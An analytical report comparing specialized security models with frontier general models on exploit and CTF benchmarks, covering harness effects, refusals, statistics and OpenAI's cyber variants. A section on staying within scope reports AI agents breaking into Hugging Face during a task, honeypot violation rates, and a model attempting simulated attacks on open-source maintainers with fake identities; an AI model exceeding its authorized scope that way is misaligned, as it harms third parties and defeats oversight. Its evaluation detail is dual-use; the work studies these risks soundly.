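# Specialized security models versus frontier general models: the head-to-head evidence

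## What counts as a specialist, and what makes a comparison fair

A specialist security model is a language model that a developer has trained further on security data or tasks to make it better at finding software flaws, breaking into networks or writing exploits. An exploit is input or code that uses a flaw to produce an effect an attacker wants. Some specialists are small, such as Cisco's Foundation-sec-8B-Reasoning, whose launch SiliconANGLE (2026) covered in January. Others come from the largest labs, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research*, ties it to OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra. The specialists' rivals are frontier general models, the strongest broad-purpose models at a given date, which nobody sells as security models.

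Defenders need to know whether a specialized or general model hacks better so they can choose a tool. Labs need to know because a security-trained variant costs money to build and guard, and risk assessors need to know which model marks the upper limit of what an attacker could do. In August 2026, these groups could have reached different answers from OpenAI alone, which offered defenders a specialist but had greater safety concerns about a general model. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialist for vetted defenders, and rated its cyber capability "High", below the "Critical" level on OpenAI's risk scale. *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed Astra, then its next general model, days earlier over critical hacking abilities in safety tests. OpenAI said only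 that it could not rule such abilities out.

### How a developer makes a specialist

The starting point is an existing model, the base model. Developers have three main ways to train it further, and many combine them.

- Continued pretraining: the developer resumes the model's original training, predicting the next piece of text, on a large body of security writing and code.
- Supervised fine-tuning: the developer trains the model to imitate worked examples, such as transcripts of solved security puzzles.
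- Reinforcement learning: the model attempts tasks, a program checks each result, and training makes the behaviour behind the successes more likely.

The choice matters because a model can know a lot about security and still be poor at practicing it. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) found that the leading models of that year scored about 70% on security knowledge questions, but 20–40% in contests where an agent had to attack and defend live systems at once. Further training on security text could plausibly raise the first score without raising the second, so a specialist's lead on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence that it is better at hacking.

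### Weights, harness and access terms

People call a system "specialized" for three reasons. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, may differ from those of a general model. Its harness, the software around the model that supplies tools, instructions, memory and a budget, may differ. Or only the access terms may differ, meaning who may use the model and which requests the provider's filters block. Here, a model counts as a specialist only if its weights differ, but a general model in a security harness is still a specialized system.

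A harness alone can greatly improve a model's results. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes a test on 40 simulated networks in which Claude Sonnet 4, a general model, captured critical assets in 3 networks with the best earlier harness and in 37 with Incalmo, a harness that leaves the planning to the model and hands the detailed commands to separate task agents. Someone who saw only the second figure might wrongly attribute it to security training.

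The effect of access is harder to separate from the effect of weights, because both system-level filters and weights can cause refusals. OpenAI sells the general GPT-5.6 Sol to approved defenders without those filters, under the name Daybreak Blue. On OpenAI's own set of sensitive security requests, removing the filters raised Sol's completion rate only from 1.5% to 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which has different weights, completed 95.0%. This means the weights caused nearly all the refusals on those requests, and only training removed them.

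That kind of training doesn't necessarily add skill, either. The first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber was a cyber variant, a specialist that a frontier lab makes from its own general model. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says the company trained it primarily to be more permissive and did not intend a significant gain in capability. A defender may care little whether a model is unable to do a task or refuses to do it, but a risk assessor cares a lot, since someone else may find a way around a refusal.

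### Three kinds of task

Exploiting a known flaw is the simplest kind of task to score. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 such tasks, built from real flaws in ordinary programs, a browser engine and the Linux kernel. The agent, meaning the model running in its harness, receives the flawed program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must retrieve a hidden string, called the flag, which it can reach only by running unauthorized code. Capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, which are puzzles from hacking competitions, are also solved by retrieving a flag.

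Finding an unknown flaw is a different job, because nobody can tell the agent where to look or whether there is anything to find. OpenAI's researchers had GPT-5.6-Cyber examine V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and it found two previously unknown flaws.

"The Last Ones", from the UK's AI Security Institute, is a cyber range, a simulated network built for exercises in which an agent must carry out a long sequence of actions across the network to complete an intrusion. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) score a model by how many of the 32 steps toward the final objective it completes.

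Whether a flaw counts as known or unknown depends on how much the tester tells the agent. Yan describes four levels in CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 flaws in open-source software. At the lowest level, the agent gets only the code. At the highest, it also gets a description of the flaw, a crash report and the official fix. CyberGym scores from different levels are not directly comparable, because the agents were given different information.

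### What a fair test holds equal

Most of the evidence on harness effects comes from ordinary programming tests, and it is mixed. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a test of 50 tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that adding one search component to otherwise identical software reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on a coding benchmark. By contrast, Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that changing the harness moved a model's pass rate by only 0 to 8 percentage points, and that all but the largest of those gaps could be chance. However, some harnesses used up to 40 times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per solved task as others.

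Part of the disagreement may come from which models people test. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites a finding that weaker models are more sensitive to the harness. *Cochise* (2026), on a harness for penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system), cites work in which more structure helped smaller models on networks of several machines. A small specialist could therefore lose in a bare harness because it lacks structure that a frontier model would hardly need. Two policies are defensible. A tester can run every model in a common harness, as Cisco's Sec-ACE benchmark does for each type of task (Yang and Karbasi, *Sec-ACE*, 2026). Or the tester can give each model the harness its maker recommends, as Wang and colleagues did, in which case the result measures the model and harness together.

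Tools can help one model and hurt another. On Cybench, a set of 40 CTF tasks, a better terminal and web search raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 17.5% to 20%, Yan reports, while GPT-4o fell from 17.5% with a plain shell to between 10% and 15%. (With 40 tasks, Sonnet's gain was a single puzzle.)

Budgets in tokens, time or money limit how long a model can keep trying. McFadyen and colleagues used data from ten models on 71 CTF tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and all ten were still improving at the limit. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, so a tight limit tends to hide their advantage. In ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped improving within half an hour, at about 15 successes. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, had 157 after two hours and, according to Yan, 204 after six.

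Accounting for cost can reverse a ranking. Opus 4.6 solved 15 ExploitGym tasks and its successor, Opus 4.7, solved only 7, because the newer model often stopped early after judging a flaw impossible to exploit. But Opus 4.7 cost an estimated $3.40 per task attempted, compared with $21.76 for Opus 4.6. Over all 898 tasks, that comes to about $440 per working exploit for Opus 4.7 and about $1,300 for Opus 4.6.

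How recent the general model is may matter more than anything else in making a comparison fair. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on its CTF challenges in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, scored 76% that November. A specialist that scored 50% would have easily beaten the August model and lost badly to the November one. Scores have kept jumping since. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hard challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. If a paper compares a new specialist with last year's general model, the result reflects the difference in the models' ages as much as the specialist's training.

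Refusals, where a model declines a task on policy grounds, also affect whether a comparison is fair. Wang and colleagues ran their main tests under special research access with the providers' filters off, and GPT-5.5 produced 120 working exploits. With OpenAI's default filters back on, every attempt failed, 88.2% of them before the model had made any tool calls, so GPT-5.5 would have ranked below GLM-5.1, which had 4 successes. Even without filters, GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23, and the benchmark scores those as failures. That scoring is right for a defender with ordinary access, but it understates what a determined user could get a model to do, which is what an assessor may want to know. It mostly understates general models, since makers of specialists often train the refusals out.

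The last condition is that the answers haven't leaked. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* that a web challenge loses its protection against AI as soon as someone publishes a solution. Specialists are more exposed to this problem, because developers would gather published solutions to train them. Answers can also reach an agent through the files in its workspace, a problem that the security vendor Endor Labs describes in a benchmark of secure coding. One remedy is to test on events later than the training data. SCONE-Bench, a collection of 405 hacked blockchain programs, includes a subset of 20 from after the models' knowledge cutoffs, and Yan reports that Claude Opus 4.5 still exploited 13 of them. The drawback of this remedy is that 20 tasks is a very small test.

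### Attempts and pass@k

Testers often let a model try each task several times and report pass@k, the share of tasks it solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving some task on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In practice a tester runs n attempts, counts c successes, and estimates pass@k for that task as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

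where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The estimate is the probability that k attempts drawn at random from the n include a success. The tester then averages over tasks.

With a large k, pass@k favors models that can solve many different tasks, even if they solve each one unreliably. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. Their pass@1 scores are therefore 70% and 20%, and their pass@3 scores are 99% and 53%. At pass@10, both score 100%.

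Allowing more attempts can reverse the ranking of two models as well as narrow the gap between them. Suppose one model always solves the same 40% of tasks and never any others, while another has a one-in-ten chance on every task. The first leads by 40% to 10% on single attempts, but the second reaches 41% with five attempts and 65% with ten. The right measure depends on the use. Pass@10 suits an attacker who can retry unnoticed, while pass@1 is closer to what matters for a defender who must check every output by hand. Comparing one model's pass@10 with another's pass@1 doesn't show which is better.

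### How large a lead has to be

Even a test that meets all these conditions samples a limited number of tasks, and luck alone will separate two equal models by a little. For success rates p₁ and p₂ on n₁ and n₂ independent tasks, the standard error of the difference is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ).

As a rule of thumb, a lead of less than about two standard errors could easily be chance. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* bases its headline on CyberGym scores of 85.6% and 83.8%, a lead of 1.8 points. If both models ran all 1,507 tasks once, the standard error of that lead is 1.3 points, so on these figures alone the specialist's win could be chance.

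When both models attempt the same tasks, a sharper test is available, because tasks that both solve or both fail carry no information about which is better. ExploitGym allows the calculation. Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120, a lead of 4.1 points with a standard error of 1.7 by the formula above. But 91 of the tasks were the same, so Mythos Preview alone solved 66 and GPT-5.5 alone solved 29. The paired standard error uses only those 95 disagreements:

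√( 66 + 29 − (66 − 29)²/898 ) / 898,

or 1.1 points. The lead goes from 2.4 standard errors to 3.8.

These calculations don't correct for unequal test conditions. Mythos Preview ran in a different harness from GPT-5.5 and had an extra file of instructions. The scoring rule also affects the comparison. Wang and colleagues credited an exploit only if it used the intended flaw. Counting every captured flag instead gives totals of 226 and 210, a gap of less than one unpaired standard error.

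The formula is also unreliable for very small samples. For the 7 and 2 completions of The Last Ones, it gives a lead of 2.6 standard errors, which looks decisive, but an exact test shows that two equal models would produce a split at least this lopsided about 7% of the time. All twenty attempts also took place on one simulated network, so they can't show how either model would perform on another.

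## OpenAI's cyber variants against the general models they come from

OpenAI announced four cyber variants in 2026: GPT-5.4-Cyber in April, GPT-5.5-Cyber in May, GPT-5.6-Cyber in August and GPT-6 Cyber in November. Comparing their scores with those of their base models is the closest thing available to a controlled experiment on specialization. Each variant starts from the same weights as its base model and is close to it in age, and the same people can run both in the same harness. The remaining difference in scores combines the effects of further training and refusals. The

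 comparison is also limited because OpenAI chose most of the tests, ran them itself and sells both kinds of model.

### What the training changed in each variant

The first variant, GPT-5.4-Cyber, seems to have differed from the general model mostly in its willingness to do security work. AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, its response to Anthropic’s Mythos for cybersecurity* describes a model that declined fewer legitimate security requests than general models do and could reverse-engineer binaries, or work out what a compiled program does without its source code. The reverse engineering could be a new skill or just work the model used to decline, and there seems to be no public score comparing GPT-5.4-Cyber with GPT-5.4.

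GPT-5.5-Cyber changed between its preview and its full release. OpenAI trained the May preview, unlike the full release, mainly to be more permissive. Users needed this permissiveness. In an example OpenAI published, a user asks GPT-5.5 for a test exploit for an already public flaw, to check that a fix works, and the default safeguards stop the chat.

The full version followed in June, and this time OpenAI published gains in skill. Neowin reported that it scored 85.6% on CyberGym, against 81.8% for GPT-5.5, and 39.5% on ExploitGym, against 25.95%. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* also gives scores of 69.8% against 63.1% on SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in browser engines. If both models ran every task once, the CyberGym lead is 2.8 standard errors and the ExploitGym lead is 6.2, so chance is unlikely to explain either.

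Refusals are a better explanation, but they probably don't account for the whole ExploitGym lead. OpenAI must have lifted at least some of its filters for GPT-5.5, because it failed every ExploitGym task when Wang and colleagues left the default filters on. The model itself could still have refused some tasks. But it would have had to refuse about a third of them to produce the whole gap, and GPT-5.4 refused only 36 of 898 when Wang and colleagues ran it without filters. So the June training very likely added some ability to write exploits.

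OpenAI wanted GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less often and to be better at finding unknown flaws and combining flaws into a working attack. It was much more willing to help than GPT-5.5-Cyber, completing 95.0% of OpenAI's sensitive security requests compared with 57.3%. Security researchers had complained of the earlier model's persistent refusals.

The skill results were mixed. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than its base model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on ExploitGym and on an internal test in which a model examines the current release of an open-source project, demonstrates the most serious flaw it can find and writes up how severe it is. But Sol did better on another internal test, which combines finding flaws with reporting them. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.6-Cyber's reports, which were sometimes shorter and less detailed.

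Sol also beat GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench, where the agent must build a full exploit for Chrome's V8 engine, with more defenses left on and less information about the flaw than in ExploitGym. The gap narrowed when OpenAI raised the limit from the standard 300 turns to 600. This fits with OpenAI's footnote that GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason at greater length and use more tokens than Sol, since a model that works more slowly will look worse under a tight limit. Some of GPT-5.6-Cyber's win on ExploitGym may also reflect extra reasoning that Sol could have used.

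OpenAI wrote that the model had improved on "some specialized cyber tasks that we directly trained for", but not by enough to change its risk rating. Jared Atkinson of the security firm SpecterOps, an early customer, said the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. A comparison with Sol would isolate the effect of the training, but Atkinson was comparing the model with earlier ones.

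OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced the fourth variant on November 5 as a model trained to find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within the scope researchers set. OpenAI rates it "Critical" for cyber capability, the same rating as its base model, GPT-6 Astra, and says it beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. This variant has the most published evidence, so most of the rest of this section is about it.

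### ExploitGym, and why its scores don't line up

OpenAI has tested each of the last three variants on ExploitGym. The agent starts from a known flaw, so the test doesn't measure its ability to find one. In the headline runs, Wang and colleagues gave each agent two hours per task and switched off the standard defenses that make flaws harder to exploit on a modern system. With the defenses on, success rates fell substantially, though not to zero. A high score therefore shows skill at one stage of an attack, against a target less protected than most real ones.

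OpenAI's figures differ a lot from the published ones. Wang and colleagues credited GPT-5.5 with 120 of 898 tasks (13.4%), while OpenAI reported 25.95% for the same model in June. The scoring rule could account for most of the gap, since Wang and colleagues' total for GPT-5.5 rises to 210 tasks (23.4%) when every captured flag counts. Differences in time limits and harnesses may explain the rest.

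OpenAI's own figures also conflict. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% on ExploitGym in June, and GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1% in OpenAI's November chart, yet OpenAI said in August that the newer model outperformed the older one on the same test. The test setup probably explains the discrepancy. According to another footnote, by August OpenAI was running ExploitGym in a new internal implementation with stricter isolation and monitoring. The June and November scores alone would suggest that OpenAI's specialized models had got worse, so only scores from the same chart are worth comparing.

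The tasks and budget used for the November scores are less clear. Astra's 42.43% matches 381 successes out of 898 to two decimals, which suggests that OpenAI ran the full set. GPT-6 Cyber's 48.5% falls between the rates for 435 and 436 successes, so it may be an average over several runs.

### GPT-6 Cyber beside GPT-6 Astra

*OpenAI, 승인된 보안 조직 전용 GPT-6 Cyber 출시* (Park, 2026) is the most useful account of the November results. This Korean-language post checks OpenAI's announcement against the system card, the safety report that accompanies the model. It compares Astra with default safeguards, Astra with refusals reduced, and GPT-6 Cyber.

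| Test | Task | Astra, default | Astra, refusals reduced | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Exploit a given flaw | 0.0% | 42.4% | 48.5% |
| ExploitGym, hardened | The same with defenses on | – | 29.69% | 36.94% |
| ExploitBench, internal version | Exploit recently disclosed flaws in V8 and Chrome | 0.0% | 39.0% | 42.0% |
| SRE-Bench | Reverse-engineer programs without source code | 62.5% | 88.0% | 92.8% |
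| Web penetration test | Find flaws in web applications without source code | 0.0% | 32.0% | 40.3% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find flaws in two JavaScript engines | – | 85.38% | 87.02% |
| RemoteExploitBench | Attack known flaws in remote test applications | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.7% |
| FrontierCyber | Attack real software and hardware | – | 96 of 288 | 90 of 288 |

In its chart, OpenAI labels the middle column's configuration "Daybreak Blue", the name of its access tier for ordinary defensive work. But Park found in OpenAI's technical documentation that customers need approval for Daybreak Red, the stricter tier for offensive testing, to reduce Astra's refusals. Ordinary Blue customers were still getting Astra with its standard safeguards, although OpenAI was extending early access. For most defenders in November, Astra's practical score on ExploitGym was therefore 0.0%. The system card also omits Astra's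 access mode for some tests, including FrontierCyber. Park put those results in the middle column because other figures in the same card match the reduced-refusal bars in the chart.

On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Cyber leads Astra by 6.1 points. If each model ran all 898 tasks once, the standard error of that lead is

√( 0.485 × 0.515/898 + 0.424 × 0.576/898 ) ≈ 2.3 points,

so the lead is 2.6 standard errors. That is probably a real difference. A paired calculation would likely make it clearer still, because two models with the same base should solve many of the same tasks, but it would need the task-by-task results.

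The announcement led with a larger figure, a 51% relative improvement on ExploitGym. Park points out that this compares GPT-6 Cyber with GPT-5.6-Cyber (48.5 divided by 32.1), so it includes the improvement from one base model generation to the next. Astra, which has no cyber specialization, already scored 10.3 points above GPT-5.6-Cyber, and specialization added the last 6.1. Even this split overstates specialization's share, because GPT-5.6-Cyber already scored above Sol, so the gain from Sol to Astra must be larger than 10.3 points.

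Leaving aside RemoteExploitBench and FrontierCyber, the specialist leads in all six comparisons, by between 1.6 points on SEC-Bench Pro and 8.3 on the web test. That consistency is better evidence than any single result. The leads are smaller than the 13.5 points that GPT-5.5-Cyber had over its base on ExploitGym in June, possibly because Astra had already learned much of what the extra training teaches. On the original ExploitBench, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100%, so no specialist could score higher. But the gap did not shrink when OpenAI turned defenses on in ExploitGym. Both models scored lower there, and the specialist led by 7.3 points, so the training may matter more on harder targets of the same kind.

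GPT-6 Cyber costs $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, twice as much as Astra, so a fixed budget buys about twice as many tokens with Astra. The models that McFadyen and colleagues tested kept improving with more tokens. If Astra behaves similarly here, the specialist's lead could shrink or disappear in a comparison at equal cost.

### Ability and willingness

The table's columns separate the effect of reduced refusals from the effect of changed weights. Moving Astra from default safeguards to reduced refusals adds no security training, but it raises the score by 42.4 points on ExploitGym and 25.5 on SRE-Bench. Moving from there to GPT-6 Cyber, which has different weights, adds another 6.1 and 4.8 points. Most of the advantage that GPT-6 Cyber appears to have over default Astra on these two tests therefore comes from reduced refusals.

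The gap is widest on RemoteExploitBench, in which OpenAI runs versions of applications such as GitLab, PostgreSQL and Jenkins with publicly known flaws in a controlled environment, and the model has to attack them from another machine. According to Park, Astra refused every task even with refusals reduced, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 94.7% and failed only one, because it could not get the exploit to work remotely. That implies a very small test of 19 tasks, but chance is not a plausible explanation for a gap this large.

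Astra refused every task in this test, so the result is almost no evidence of its ability. The other tests suggest that it could do much of this work. It is within 9 points of GPT-6 Cyber, or slightly ahead, on every other test in the table, and the tasks here involve known flaws in common software, which are not the hardest targets. A penetration tester still needs GPT-6 Cyber for such jobs because Astra refuses them. A risk assessor could treat GPT-6 Cyber's score as a rough estimate of what Astra could do if someone got around its refusals.

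Refusals could also explain the 6.1-point gap on ExploitGym if Astra declined about one in eight tasks and would have solved those at its normal rate. That many refusals is conceivable for a model that refuses all of RemoteExploitBench. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber leads even when Astra doesn't refuse, which is evidence against this explanation, but a published refusal count for each test would settle the question.

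### Irregular's results on real systems

The outside evidence comes from Irregular, which also tested Astra before its release. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* explains that its FrontierCyber suite uses real, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws and no set path to a solution, so the agent has to find its own way to an attacker's goal. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* says the suite is built this way because finding a flaw doesn't amount to an attack. The flawed code may not run in the deployed configuration, or the attacker may have no way to reach it. Tests with known solutions are repeatable, but they only cover routes that somebody has already planted or documented.

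On this suite the specialist has no lead. GPT-6 Cyber solved 90 of 288 challenges, or 31.3%, and Astra solved 96, or 33.3%. The standard error of the difference is

√( 0.3125 × 0.6875/288 + 0.3333 × 0.6667/288 ) ≈ 3.9 points,

so Astra's 2.1-point advantage is about half a standard error, which is what chance alone would often produce. Nobody should conclude that specialization made the model worse. At two standard errors either way, the result is compatible with anything from a 10-point deficit for GPT-6 Cyber to a lead of nearly 6 points. That range just about reaches the lead that OpenAI measured on ExploitGym, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other.

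Still, the pattern makes sense if the extra training mostly improved the skills that OpenAI's own tests measure. In ExploitGym, the agent receives a flaw and must produce an exploit. That task is well suited to training because a program can check the answer. In FrontierCyber, the agent must also choose what to look at and notice when a discovery isn't worth pursuing, so general ability may matter more.

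Riley reports that Irregular judged the two models broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. Neither model got past fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own challenge set. The result on long tasks is interesting because one might expect a general model to plan better. It may rest on few cases, though, since CyScenarioBench, Irregular's suite of long scenarios, had ten scenarios when Astra was tested on it in September.

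The same evaluator's figures show how much larger the effect of a new generation is. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular measured an average success rate of 59% for Astra and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the September version of FrontierCyber, Astra solved 38% of the challenges and Sol 15%, a gap of 23 points between two general models released within months of each other. (The September suite had 226 challenges and the November one 288, so Astra's 38% and 33% are not comparable.)

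### The Linux and Firefox campaigns

OpenAI has also used its specialized models on live software. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automated pipeline in which some agents search the Linux kernel for flaws, and later stages validate the findings, judge whether they are exploitable and write patches. One run validated and patched 948 flaws that would let an ordinary user of a machine take full control of it, at an API cost of $1.2 million. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the cost at about $1,280 per flaw. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, notes that people were already discussing a third of the flaws publicly.

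Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws and built working exploits for 948, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same research harness. The 5.7-to-1 ratio is far larger than any in the benchmark table, but specialization does not necessarily explain it.

The comparison between Sol's 166 exploits and GPT-6 Cyber's 948 doesn't show how much specialization helped, because GPT-6 Cyber also comes from a newer and much stronger base model. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would need to run Sol, GPT-5.6-Cyber, Astra and GPT-6 Cyber through the pipeline. The published comparison covers only the weakest and the strongest of these. Specialization would account for most of the gain if Astra built 300 exploits, but little of it if Astra built 850.

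There is weak evidence about one of the missing models. In August, OpenAI said it had used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find over 400 flaws that could lead to the same kind of takeover in "a popular operating system kernel". If that kernel was Linux and the effort was similar, specialization more than doubled the yield within the GPT-5.6 generation. But both conditions are guesses, and finding such a flaw is easier than building a working exploit. The ExploitGym scores, which all come from one chart, suggest that the new generation mattered more than specialization.

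A run like this also has the weaknesses that Irregular identifies in any discovery campaign on live software. The result depends on the choice of system, the timing, the tools, the operators and luck, and nobody can repeat it cleanly once the flaws are public. The Firefox campaign is even harder to use as a comparison because OpenAI gave no figure for Astra on the same code. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla rated high severity, and showed that 30 known issues were worse than people had thought. Mozilla has shipped fixes for many of the flaws, which is good evidence that the model does valuable work, but not that the work needed a specialist.

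### Staying within scope

A model trained to attack and not to decline might be more likely to attack things it shouldn't. For the GPT-6 Cyber launch, OpenAI tested for this with ExploitGym Honeypot. The test is based on a July incident in which agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing an assigned task. As Riley describes it, the model gets a hard task, and OpenAI deliberately leaves the services around the target easy to break into. A run counts as a violation if the model attacks one of those services.

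Without deployment safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber violated the scope in 5.51% of graded runs, GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%, and Astra in 0%. With the instructions added, GPT-6 Cyber's rate fell to 0%.

Unless OpenAI ran many more than 1,400 attempts per model, the difference between 0.07% and 0% is too small to show that specialization raised the violation rate. A single violation in about 1,400 runs would give 0.07%, and if Astra had no violations in the same number of runs, its true rate could still be as high as 0.2%.

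The 5.51% rate is substantial, but GPT-5.6-Cyber's base model, GPT-5.6 Sol, appears to have done much worse. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol strayed outside its permitted target 48% of the time, against 0% for Astra. If the 48% figure comes from the same test as the 5.51% or a similar one, the specialist in that generation stayed in scope far more often than the general model. General models also exceed their scope in outside tests. The UK's AI Security Institute identified 19 such events in a cyber evaluation that began in July, and OpenAI says that two involved Sol and the others involved another lab's models.

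Training aimed at the problem seems to have driven the rates down. OpenAI made staying within authorized limits an explicit goal for GPT-6 Cyber, alongside skill. Such training also makes the honeypot result less reassuring, since a model can learn to avoid one kind of trap without becoming careful in general. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised it to clarify how the honeypot test relates to training and to the Hugging Face incident, and to warn that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Socket reports that Astra, the model with the 0% rate, did fail in independent evaluations, where it attempted simulated attacks on the maintainers of open-source software and created fake identities.

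## Models fine-tuned on capture-the-flag and exploit tasks, as tested by their makers

OpenAI can build a specialist from one of the strongest general models in the world, but most developers have to start from a smaller open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). They then compare the result with other companies' general models. Such a comparison measures both how much the training added to the base model and how far the specialist still is from the best general model. A specialist can improve greatly on its base model and still be far behind the best general model, and makers tend not to separate the two results in their headlines.

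### The puzzles in the test sets

Most of these comparisons use CTF tasks, and the best-known set is *Cybench*. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) built it from 40 tasks in four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The agent gets a description, some starter files and a Linux machine where it can run commands. The team also wrote a solution script for every task, which guarantees that it is solvable.

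Cybench measures a task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it in the original contest, which ranges from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested eight models, and none could solve a task that had taken humans more than 11 minutes unless it was guided by subtasks, which are questions about the intermediate steps. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 46.8% of these questions correctly but solved only 10% of the tasks without them.

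Sixteen of the 40 Cybench tasks are about cryptography and only two are about exploiting compiled programs, so a high score is weak evidence of the exploit-writing skill that ExploitGym measures. Cryptography is also the first CTF category that AI mastered, according to Macaulay and colleagues.

Evaluations that use Cybench often include two easier benchmarks. InterCode-CTF comes from a contest for high-school students, and its authors needed an average of 3.5 minutes per task. NYU CTF Bench comes from a university-level contest and covers 2017 to 2023, so models may have read the published solutions. Zhang and colleagues point to a sign of this in the NYU team's own tests, where Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 finals but got no points on the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended. Cybench's tasks were recent in 2024, but every specialized model discussed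 below is newer than all of them.

### Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo

Good training data for CTF agents is scarce because organizers usually shut down the challenge servers after a contest. However, thousands of write-ups remain in which participants explain how they solved a task. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Zero*, turned 6,188 of these into practice transcripts without running any commands. DeepSeek-V3, a general open-weight model, played both a contestant who had not seen the solution and a simulated terminal that had access to it and could give hints when the contestant got stuck. The team kept transcripts that ended in the correct flag and used 9,464 of them to fine-tune several open-weight models, the largest of which had 32 billion parameters.

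The team then gave each model one attempt at each of 323 tasks: 91 from InterCode-CTF, 192 from NYU CTF Bench and all 40 from Cybench. It left out 17 tasks from the first two sets, mostly because their servers no longer worked. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B solved 71 tasks (22.0%) before the training and 108 (33.4%) after it. That gain is 3.3 standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be luck. All eight models the team trained improved on all three sets.

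The same team followed up with real challenges instead of simulated ones in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They packaged 658 challenges from an educational archive to run automatically. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder attempted them, sometimes with a write-up as a hint, and solved 274. The team kept at most two successes per challenge, which left 486 transcripts, about 5% as many as Cyber-Zero used. Qwen3-32B reached a pass@1 of 31.9% after fine-tuning on these transcripts, measured with three attempts per task.

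The size of the gain is slightly unclear because the team reports two scores for the base model. The score is 20.3% in the main results, which makes the gain 11.6 points, but 22.0% elsewhere, which makes it 9.9. With either baseline, training on 486 transcripts of real attempts raised the score nearly as much as training on 9,464 simulated ones.

The CTF-Dojo results set both specialists beside the general models:

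| Model | InterCode-CTF | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 60.0% | 4.7% | 5.0% | 20.3% |
| CTF-Dojo-32B | 83.5% | 10.4% | 17.5% | 31.9% |
| Cyber-Zero-32B | 82.4% | 13.5% | 17.5% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.5% | 6.2% | 27.5% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.3% | 14.1% | 17.5% | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 16.7% | 25.0% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.8% | 18.2% | 30.0% | 39.0% |

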